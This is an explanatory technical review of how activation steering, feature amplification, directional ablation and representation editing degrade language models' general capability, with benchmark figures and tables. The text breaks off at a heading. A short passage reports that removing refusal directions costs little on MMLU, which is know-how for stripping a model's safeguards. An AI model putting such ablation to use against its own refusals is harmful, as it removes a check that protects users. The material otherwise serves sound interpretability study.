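# Why Stronger Activation Interventions Degrade a Language Model's General Capability

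## What is an activation intervention, and what does it mean to push it harder?

An activation intervention is a change to a language model's activations while the model runs, made so that a behaviour becomes more or less likely. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). The prompt stays the same, and usually the trained weights do too. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built an intervention from a model's activations on the words "Love" and "Hate". The unmodified model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the intervention it wrote a declaration of love. Researchers have since tried the same approach on refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to think.

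Most of these interventions have a number that sets their strength. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found that larger values made Llama 2 Chat's open-ended answers worse, as judged by GPT-4 and human readers, so they used a smaller range. It isn't obvious why this happens, or why a vector for sycophancy should make a model worse at arithmetic. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, because experimenters need direct access to the activations.

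### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which predict the next token using a stack of similar layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example. The tokenizer turns the word into a number, say 1777, and a lookup table turns the number into a vector. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which many steering experiments use, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

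The vector is the start of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) popularised the view that each token has a running vector, and that every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it rather than replacing it.

Each layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes the usual order of operations. A normalization layer rescales a copy of the residual stream to a standard size. The attention block works on that copy and adds its output to the stream. A second normalization layer then does the same for the feed-forward block. The normalization layers rescale only the copies, so the stream itself can grow to whatever size the additions produce.

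Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head (Llama 2 7B has 32 per layer) multiplies every token's normalized activation by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. The queries and keys determine the attention scores, and the values determine what information moves (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, 2025). Changing one activation can therefore alter both which tokens get weight and what they contribute. The feed-forward block, by contrast, transforms each token's activation separately, using matrices with a non-linear function between them.

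After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) covers this stage in detail. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. An edit at a middle layer therefore affects every later layer, and the token it influences becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

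### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". This pattern is inconsistent even in word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one test of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

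The hypothesis has a strong form, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak form, that some are. Lee and colleagues list clear counterexamples to the strong form, including studies in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, and others in which models represent numbers along a spiral. Many features support the weak form, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but Lee and colleagues argue that it is close to unfalsifiable, and that evidence for one feature in one layer of one model does not carry over to other features, layers or models. Whether a feature appears to be a direction also depends heavily on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone"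 with 99% accuracy.

Braun lists further properties that a direction needs for steering to work well. It should point the same way in every context, moving along it should change the concept's strength smoothly, and it should be orthogonal to the directions of other concepts, so that a push along one doesn't change the others. Models meet these conditions only in part. Braun also warns that the smooth scaling may saturate past some length, which suggests that pushing hard could cause problems.

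### Building a steering vector

The standard method uses contrasting examples. For example, a multiple-choice question from a dataset on short-term thinking might be "Would you prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week?" The experimenter runs the model on the question followed by the letter of the impatient answer, then again with the letter of the patient one, and each time records the activation at that letter in a chosen layer. Everything before the letter is identical, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what is unrelated to the choice. Panickssery and colleagues averaged this difference over hundreds of question pairs, while Turner and colleagues had earlier used a single pair of prompts.

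Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the result as a difference of means, v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the mean activation over examples that show the target behaviour and μ₋ the mean over examples that don't. Steering then replaces the residual stream h at the chosen layer by

h + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α pushes against the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found layer 13 and its neighbours most effective in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat.

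The formula adds the same αv whether the model was already about to show the behaviour or was nowhere near it, so two prompts' activations can end up in quite different places after the same addition. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) highlights this limitation.

### Other kinds of intervention

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active components out of a dictionary of many thousands. Each component, called a feature, has its own direction, and people can often read it as one concept. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, amplify a feature with the same addition as before, h + αv_f, where v_f is the feature's direction. Other researchers instead clamp the feature, fixing its activity at a chosen value.

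Directional ablation removes the part of an activation h that lies along a chosen direction. If u is a unit vector in that direction, h·u measures how much of h lies along it, and ablation replaces h with h − (h·u)u. The amount removed depends on the activation, so there is no α to increase.

Representation editing replaces an activation with a learned function of that activation. One widely used version, LoReFT, computes h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), where h is the original activation. The matrix R selects a few directions, Wh + b gives the new learned coordinates along them, and the rest of the activation is unchanged. The term also covers methods that train the model itself to produce altered activations.

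"Harder" means something slightly different in each case. For an added vector, it usually means a larger α, but it can also mean adding the vector at more layers or token positions. Papers differ in which positions they steer. Turner and colleagues steered a subset, while Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the user's prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, includes one method in both a single-layer and an all-layer version. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless later layers cancel it, so adding the same vector at ten successive layers puts roughly ten times as much into the stream. With ablation, pushing harder means removing more directions, or removing them in more places. With learned editing, it means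 letting the function change more directions or act at more sites. Some methods instead rotate the activation, and the experimenter controls their strength through the angle. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), such settings have no direct counterpart in α.

### Why α needs a yardstick

Even among methods that just add a vector, values of α are hard to compare across papers. The size of the push also depends on the length (or norm) of v, and its effect depends on how long the activation already was. Activations get longer with depth because each layer adds to them. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that this growth was exponential in every model it covers, with different growth patterns even within one model family.

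The remedy is to express the push as a fraction. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the relative strength η as the length of the added vector divided by the mean length of unsteered activations at that layer:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

Suppose a steering vector has length 5. With invented but plausible values for r, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Where the vector goes in | Typical activation length r | α | Length of αv | η |
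|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Late layer | 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Late layer | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 |

The same α makes a large relative change to the activation at the early layer and a small one at the late layer. η also indicates roughly how far the intervention turns the activation. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, η = 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees, η = 0.5 by about 27 degrees and η = 1 by 45 degrees.

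This definition assumes that activations in a layer have a typical length, which is true for most tokens. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that from the fourth layer on, the standard deviation of the lengths within a layer was at most 8.5% of the mean in its four main models, and at most 14.6% in all eight it covers. The first token is the exception. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every text, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that this marker's activation is up to 310 times the usual length. Including one such token in an average over a hundred makes r about four times too large, and therefore η about four times too small. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids the average by scaling each push to the length of the activation it modifies.

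Measuring an intervention's strength in raw units, rather than as a fraction of the activation's norm, can produce false discoveries. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) added raw difference vectors to Qwen3 models of several sizes. The same coefficient shifted activations by 12% to 27% of their norm, with no clear relation to model size. Yet under the naive procedure, models seemed steadily easier to steer as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This trend was no longer significant when strengths were set as fractions of the norm and the layer and strength were chosen on separate data. The effect appeared only when raw units were combined with the choice of metric and a fixed layer and strength. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't rule out a moderate upward trend.

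η measures the dose and nothing more. When Raj replaced the steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, the target behaviour barely moved. Two interventions with equal η can differ in direction and in layer, and either difference may matter more than the size.

### How researchers measure the damage

The most direct measure is how well the steered model still predicts ordinary text. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over all tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, which is roughly the uncertainty of a fair choice among ten options. Raj computes the change on 32,768 tokens of Wikipedia text per model and compares each model only with its unsteered version, because absolute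 values aren't comparable across different tokenizers.

Perplexity responds to very small disturbances, but it can miss some kinds of damage. It depends on the test text. When Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings to GPT-2 XL, perplexity went down on sentences about weddings, so a test set that happens to match the steering topic can hide harm. The model also only predicts the next token of something a person wrote, so perplexity doesn't measure how well it continues from its own mistakes, as it must in a long answer.

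One can also use the unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the steered model's output. Khan and colleagues do this to filter out broken text, marking a completion as degenerate if its perplexity exceeds e⁵ (about 148). They also filter out completions that have fewer than five tokens or repeat any token more than 15 times in a row. The repetition rule catches text that the perplexity threshold can miss, because an endlessly repeated word is easy to predict and can therefore have low perplexity.

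Benchmarks test whether the model can still perform tasks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Panickssery and colleagues drew ten questions per subject, cut the options to two, and recorded the average probability the model gave the right answer. That average can fall as the model loses confidence, even before any of its answers change, whereas Raj counts only right and wrong answers. With two options, guessing scores 50% on average, which leaves a narrower range of scores in which damage can show. This version of MMLU also scores only a single answer letter, so it can't detect reasoning errors that develop over several sentences.

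GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, requires a worked answer, though only the final number is graded. It is slower to run, and samples tend to be small. Raj uses 64 questions, so each is worth 1.6 percentage points, and only a large loss in any one condition would stand out from chance.

Some researchers use such scores to limit interventions. Raj sets a capability budget, the largest benchmark loss an intervention may cause, at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and applies it to MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. The budget limits losses only on the tests it is applied to. In Raj's experiments, a model could still do worse on GSM8K and on Wikipedia text under interventions chosen to stay within the budget.

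To score free-form answers, most studies use another language model as a judge. Yang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the target concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. They combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. Coherence here means that the answer is readable and on topic. A fluent, relevant answer can get full marks despite a factual error, which is one reason Yang and colleagues also test knowledge, mathematics and safety. They found that the ranking of steering methods depends on which side effect is measured.

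The judge's scores also depend on which answers it is given. Raj used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate steered and unsteered answers for the target behaviour, but did not check its ratings against human ones. Before the rating, Raj removed every set containing an answer that never ended. This excluded 12 of 288 sets, all from Llama 3.1 8B under steering. Removing them is reasonable for measuring how sycophantic the answers are, but an answer that never ends is about as clear a sign of damage as steering produces, and the judge's averages don't include those 12 sets.

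## How much capability is lost as steering gets stronger?

Weak steering usually lowers benchmark scores by a few points at most, but strong steering can make a model repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit. How quickly capability falls as steering gets stronger depends on the model, the behaviour and the test. For ordinary steering vectors, the most careful measurements come from Raj, who set the acceptable loss in advance and then tested each chosen strength on questions not used to choose it.

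### Steering on a fixed budget

Raj steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The seven target behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, wanting to keep running, preferring short-term rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. Each behaviour can be strengthened or weakened, so there are 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

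For each model and behaviour, Raj first picked the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, without looking at capability. Raj then tried several steering strengths (α) and chose the one with the largest effect that kept capability loss within the allowed limit on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of an event). If no strength met the limit, α stayed at zero. Finally, Raj tested on new questions without changing the settings. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and capability loss stayed within the limit on all three tests.

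| Budget (points) | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Settings that survived | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The last column matters at the 1-point budget because 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable strength there. On new questions, 23 of the other 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 kept the capability loss within the budget. Across all budgets, the settings moved the probability of the target answer by a moderate 12 percentage points on average.

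The 1-point row probably overstates the damage, as Raj acknowledges. A setting passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its accuracy change was within the budget. Suppose steering flips 90 of 1,500 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the lower end of the interval is more than a point below zero and the setting fails. The same uncertainty matters much less with a 3-point budget.

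The settings chosen for the 3-point budget did more harm on two tests that the budget didn't cover. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Because the GSM8K sample was small, only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically distinguishable from zero. The average has better support because it pools all 56, though their sampling errors aren't independent because they share the same questions.

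Perplexity correlated strongly with relative steering strength η, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.57 for the loss on GSM8K, though part of that gap may be noise from the small GSM8K sample.

In written answers, Llama 3.1 left 7 of 24 responses unfinished when Raj steered it away from refusal and 5 of 24 when Raj steered it towards hallucination, even with room for 4,096 tokens. Both settings came from the 3-point budget. Across the four models, steering against hallucination didn't reduce it in written answers. The judge's average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards hallucination or against it. This could be because damage of any kind produces more false statements, but the rise is small and Raj doesn't test that explanation.

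### Why a benchmark can miss the damage

The same vector can barely change a model's MMLU score and still lower its GSM8K score by 10 points, partly because the vector is added a different number of times in the two tests. Bhandari and Wade (2026) observed this in *Steering Under Compression* when they steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested each model in its normal form and in quantized versions, which store every weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory.

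Bhandari and Wade had planned to use MMLU as their main capability test, but accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried. Their method steered only the last token at each step, and their version of MMLU takes a single step, so the model read the whole question unsteered and was steered once, just before it answered. On GSM8K, the model writes up to 512 tokens and is steered at each one, so errors can build up. When they steered every position instead, including the question, MMLU accuracy fell from 80% to 36%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

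MMLU has been called "dose-blind", but that description applies only to steering at the last token. It may still apply to Raj's budgets, because Raj's steering also starts where the answer begins, and MMLU and ARC-Challenge answers are very short. HellaSwag requires the model to score whole sentence endings, which gives steering more tokens to act on. HellaSwag often came closest to exceeding its budget for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For Llama 3.1, MMLU usually came closest, so the number of steered tokens can't fully explain the results.

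Bhandari and Wade measured how much GSM8K accuracy a model loses for a given change in behaviour, rather than for a given α. They steered for positive or negative sentiment, found the strength that produced half of the largest effect they had seen, and compared accuracy at that strength with the unsteered model's. The average loss in the uncompressed models was between 2 and 5 points. That's less than Raj's 10, but their method helps keep the figure low. If accuracy fell by 10 points or more at half of the maximum effect, they moved down to 40% and then 30% of it, whereas Raj kept the most effective strength that the budget allowed.

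Quantization made little difference to how much capability the models lost from steering. When steering had the same effect on sentiment, the 8-bit models lost about 1 point less than the uncompressed ones and the 4-bit models about 1.7 points less, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. However, compressing Mistral to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K score by 18 points before any steering, far more than moderate steering did.

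### Where the collapse starts

The second behaviour steered in the same experiments was the length of the model's reasoning. Its failures are easy to count, so it shows clearly what happens at high steering strengths. A generation counted as a failure if it never ended or became repetitive. Steering towards longer answers worked gradually at first, with Qwen2.5's median answer growing from 203 to 258 tokens as α rose from 0 to 40. At higher values of α, answers ran on towards the 2,048-token limit, and eventually all of them failed. Steering towards shorter answers had almost no gradual stage. Answers became 12% to 30% shorter, depending on the model, and at the next strengths tested the models produced nothing.

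Accuracy also fell sharply at the strengths where many generations failed. In Bhandari and Wade's estimates, the average loss on GSM8K was 8 points at strengths where fewer than 5% of generations failed and 53 points at strengths where at least 30% did.

The strengths that were free of such failures differ enormously between models in raw units. Because the steering vectors all had length 1, dividing α by the typical activation length gives the relative strength η:

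| Model | Typical activation length | Range of α with few failures | Largest η in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267.1 | −40 to 40 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | −200 to 200 | 0.50 |

The largest safe α is 50 times higher for Gemma than for Mistral, but in relative terms the two are close. The widest gap in η, between Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, is less than sixfold. Even this gap may be overestimated, because if the averages include the very large activations that some models have at the first token, Qwen2.5's typical length is too high and its η too low. The tested strengths were also widely spaced. Qwen2.5 worked normally at 40 and failed at 60, so its limit could be anywhere between them.

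### What happens to the text

Benchmarks count wrong answers but don't show how an answer goes wrong. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) examined how outputs go wrong in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, using summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers. They steered 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, at strengths from −5 to 5. A strength of 1 adds the unscaled difference of means.

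Weak steering had little effect on quality. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama was steered for sentiment, its summaries matched the human-written ones equally well at every strength from −1.5 to 1.5, and got steadily worse beyond that range. Above a strength of 2, quality dropped substantially in all the models.

As steering got stronger, the summaries degraded in two stages. The model first invented facts that suited the steering direction. For example, a summary steered towards good news might report good news that wasn't in the article. Steering for sentiment caused much more of this than steering for ease of reading. At higher strengths, the model repeated words associated with the direction. The invented facts are harder to catch than the repetition because the summary still reads well.

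Beyond a certain point, stronger steering also stops increasing the target behaviour. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 but were lower at 5, because the text had broken down. Toxicity had no useful range in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The model produced almost no toxic text below a strength of 2, and at that strength its summaries had already deteriorated. Braun and colleagues think safety training is the likely reason, since it had taught the model to avoid toxic text.

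Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. They gave models prompts such as "Tell a story" and tried to make the answers concern one of 60 concepts, such as carrots. They did not vary each method's strength, so the results don't show how fluency changes as steering gets stronger. But they do show the same trade-off across methods. In base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, the steering methods that got the concept into the text also made it considerably less fluent. One model steered towards carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over.

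The instruction-tuned versions of the same models stayed fluent, but mainly because steering had so little effect that their answers were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones. A high fluency score under steering is therefore a good result only if the behaviour also changed.

The same experiments cast doubt on the common practice of checking fluency by having a second model compute the perplexity of the steered model's output. Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between this perplexity and the judge's fluency scores. A string of repeated carrots had a perplexity of 4.3, lower than the 17.5 of a fluent sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun. This problem doesn't affect Raj's perplexity figures, which come from human-written text. The share of distinct words in the output matched the judge's scores far better than perplexity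 did, with a correlation of 0.81.

### Amplified features

Steering with sparse autoencoder features is, in principle, more targeted. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test and one of the few on a large commercial model. It steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, each at nine settings between −20 and 20. MMLU accuracy held up between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable. Results were similar on a test of questions about medical research.

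The researchers were surprised that all 29 features had the same tolerable range. But they had chosen those features from millions, all for related subjects. They also sampled only ten answers per question, so noise could hide small losses inside the range. MMLU scores could at least reflect damage here, because Anthropic steered the entire prompt, including the question.

Smaller models have a similar problem. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that clamping features in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so the extra refusals don't explain the lower scores.

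Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found larger losses with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour, such as being funny, and the tool generates examples with and without it, searches for features that distinguish them, and sets how much to change each one. Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 descriptions on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. They also tested putting the description in the prompt, with and without Auto Steer. GPT-4o-mini scored coherence and behaviour, each out of 5.

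| | Unsteered | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B:** MMLU | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| **Llama 70B:** MMLU | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Coherence | 4.95 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one, compared with the unsteered versions. Prompting did not measurably reduce accuracy. Some of the drop under Auto Steer comes from answers that were counted as wrong because the model never gave its choice in the required form, though those answers also tended to be incoherent. More generally, the least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent 70% to 90%.

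The tool chose one setting for each description, so these results don't show how capability changes with steering strength. A weaker setting might have reduced capability much less. Sprejer and colleagues measured the loss from using the tool as a customer would.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, varied the strength and got better results. The task was to write one question about a debate topic, and steering was used to control the kind of question, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. As the strength rose in Llama 3.1 8B, the questions increasingly matched the intended kind while fluency stayed high, but with further increases fluency fell. At the best strength, more than 90% of the questions matched for four of the seven kinds.

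This case is easier because Morise chose features under a limit on how far they could move the model from a reference set of texts. Each answer also covered only a single question, so errors had little room to build up.

### The comparison with prompting

Prompting is a useful baseline because it changes the same behaviour without directly modifying the activations. If prompting for humour lowers MMLU accuracy as much as steering for humour does, the behaviour is causing the loss rather than the intervention. Sprejer and colleagues' results suggest that the intervention is the cause. The 8-billion-parameter model did worst when steered to be educational, a behaviour well suited to exam questions. Its accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing would give.

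Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with far more methods. In both of their Gemma 2 models, any activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than the best prompting method also caused more side effects on average. Simple steering vectors fell furthest behind prompting. On the 2-billion-parameter model, with each method at its best setting, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.01, while a difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. One learned method raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered the answers' relevance to the instruction by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

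Steering can do better than prompting on other tasks. Macocco and colleagues found all three steering methods better than prompting at removing toxicity, though worse at adding a concept. In five of seven cases, Morise got closer to the intended kind of question by steering Gemma 2 9B than by prompting it, counting only steering strengths with near-perfect scores for fluency and format. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned vectors against eight kinds of social bias and found that steering affected MMLU scores less than prompting, fine-tuning or one other method did. This result depends on MMLU alone, which can miss damage if the vectors are applied only at the end of the question.

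Steering doesn't necessarily reduce capability more than prompting does. The results that favour steering come from tuned vectors and narrow tasks, while those that favour prompting come mostly from tests of general-purpose steering methods that have to handle many behaviours.

### Where the curve bends

In the curves that cover a range of steering strengths, quality changes little around zero and then falls, often steeply. The curve isn't always level near zero, however. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction of these interventions eliminated the gains or turned them into losses.

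The steering strength at which capability starts to fall depends a good deal on the model, but it's hard to rank models from this evidence. In Raj's experiments, 4 of Mistral's 5 settings survived at the 1-point budget, while none of Llama 2's 3 did. But at 3 points, Mistral had the lowest survival rate of the four models, with 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, with 12 of 14. With so few settings per model, a couple of borderline cases can change the order.

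Larger models seem to tolerate stronger steering. Braun and colleagues found that they stayed coherent and faithful to the article at strengths that broke smaller ones. This could simply mean that steering affects larger models less, and Macocco and colleagues did find that it became less effective as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The Auto Steer results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Steering raised the behaviour score by nearly the same amount in the 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.48) as in the smaller one (0.56), yet the larger model lost less than half as much coherence. However, this is only one pair of models, and they come from different releases.

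The loss also depends on which behaviour is steered, even within one model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, summaries got much worse once toxicity steering passed a strength of 1, while sentiment steering did no harm up to 1.5. When Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer on a model of the same size, it still scored about 61% on MMLU when steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but only about 32% when steered to be humorous. Exam answers are already fairly concise and diplomatic, so steering towards those traits may have required little change. In Morise's experiments, fluency started to fall at lower strengths for questions about causes and evidence than for other kinds of question.

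A steering strength that is safe on one set of prompts may be harmful on another. Yang and colleagues chose their settings on English instructions and then tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For the difference-of-means vector on the smaller Gemma model, the gain on the concept was 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But the losses more than doubled outside English, from 0.26 to 0.58 for fluency and from 0.27 to 0.61 for relevance.

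We know least about how the choice of layer affects capability loss. The most effective layers in Raj's experiments were between 35% and 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, and between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Morise steered Gemma 2 9B successfully at layers 20 and 31 of 42, so the range of workable layers can be wide. But Raj measured capability only at the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, so a neighbouring layer with a slightly weaker effect might cause much less capability loss.

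## Do ablation and representation editing cause the same damage?

Steering and changing a model's weights cause much the same kind of damage, but ablation causes a different kind. Removing a few arbitrary directions from an activation usually does little harm, but removing directions that carry information the model needs can do a lot. Adding a vector, as steering does, can cause harm even in a random direction if the vector is long enough.

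### How much ablation can remove

Full directional ablation subtracts the whole component of an activation h along a unit vector u. A partial version removes only a fraction β of it:

h − β(h·u)u

where β runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full ablation).

Suppose an activation h has length 100 and a component of 12 along u. Full ablation removes a vector of length 12, so the relative strength η is 0.12. Ablation can never make η exceed 1, because no component is longer than the vector it belongs to. An added vector αv, however, can be many times longer than the activation. Ablation also doesn't change an activation that has no component along u, whereas steering shifts the activation of every token it is applied to by the same amount.

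An activation's component along a random direction is usually tiny. If the activation has 4,096 entries, the component is typically about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of the activation's length.

These limits apply to one direction at one layer, but experimenters can make ablation stronger by removing more directions or ablating at more layers. To remove several directions, they subtract the activation's projection onto the space the directions span, so that any overlap is removed only once. Once they have removed as many independent directions as the activation has entries, nothing is left of the activation. If they ablate at only one layer, later layers can write the component back into the residual stream. Ablating at every layer prevents this, but it also deletes anything else those layers would have written along that direction.

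Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared the removal of one, two, three and five directions. In Qwen2.5 3B, answers started to lose coherence at three. They suspect that the extra directions overlap with ones that support general abilities. When researchers remove refusal in this way, the measured cost ranges from almost nothing on MMLU in ordinary chat models to typically 5% to 30% of the score on reasoning tests in models that reason at length, according to Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*

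### Erasing grammar from BERT

The best evidence on how damage grows with the number of directions removed comes from BERT, a small 2018 language model whose activations have 768 entries. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property such as part of speech from the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no such classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

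Removing any directions might hurt the model, whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The unmodified model's accuracy was 94%.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy, targeted removal | Accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
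| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The last column gives a dose-response curve for arbitrary damage. Removing a third of the space lowered the score by about 4 points and removing three quarters lowered it by 38, so the curve is nearly flat at first and then steep, like many steering curves. But the number of directions removed matters less than what information they carry. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered the score by 32 points, about seven times as much as removing 264 random directions.

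BERT's task was easy here because the word it had to predict was visible in the input. When the word was hidden, accuracy started at 57%. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33%, while random removal lowered it only to 55%. The edits were also made just before the output layer, so their effects could not spread through later layers.

The method removed so many directions that it also removed other information, a weakness that Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) examined in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. When they repeated the experiment, erasing grammatical relations took 779 projections, more than the 768 entries in the activation. Removing 779 random directions leaves nothing, so it is unsurprising that this control did more harm than the targeted removal.

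They then tried two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, which need to remove only one direction per class. Removing 12 to 45 random directions never lowered the score by more than about 0.4 points, while removing the same number of targeted directions lowered it by 4 to 29. The damage was also selective. After mean projection erased the 12 parts of speech, BERT failed on every conjunction and on most determiners (words like "the"), but its accuracy on verbs and prepositions didn't change.

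When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct grammatical labels alongside the edited activations and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose to about 97%. This suggests that most of the loss came from missing information, because adding the labels should not have repaired unrelated damage. But retraining may also have taught the output layer to handle unusual activations, so the test isn't conclusive.

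Random controls need more than one draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) deleted all but a few random directions from a model's activations. With as few as three directions left, accuracy could match the full model's or fall far below it, depending on which directions were kept.

### Zero or the mean

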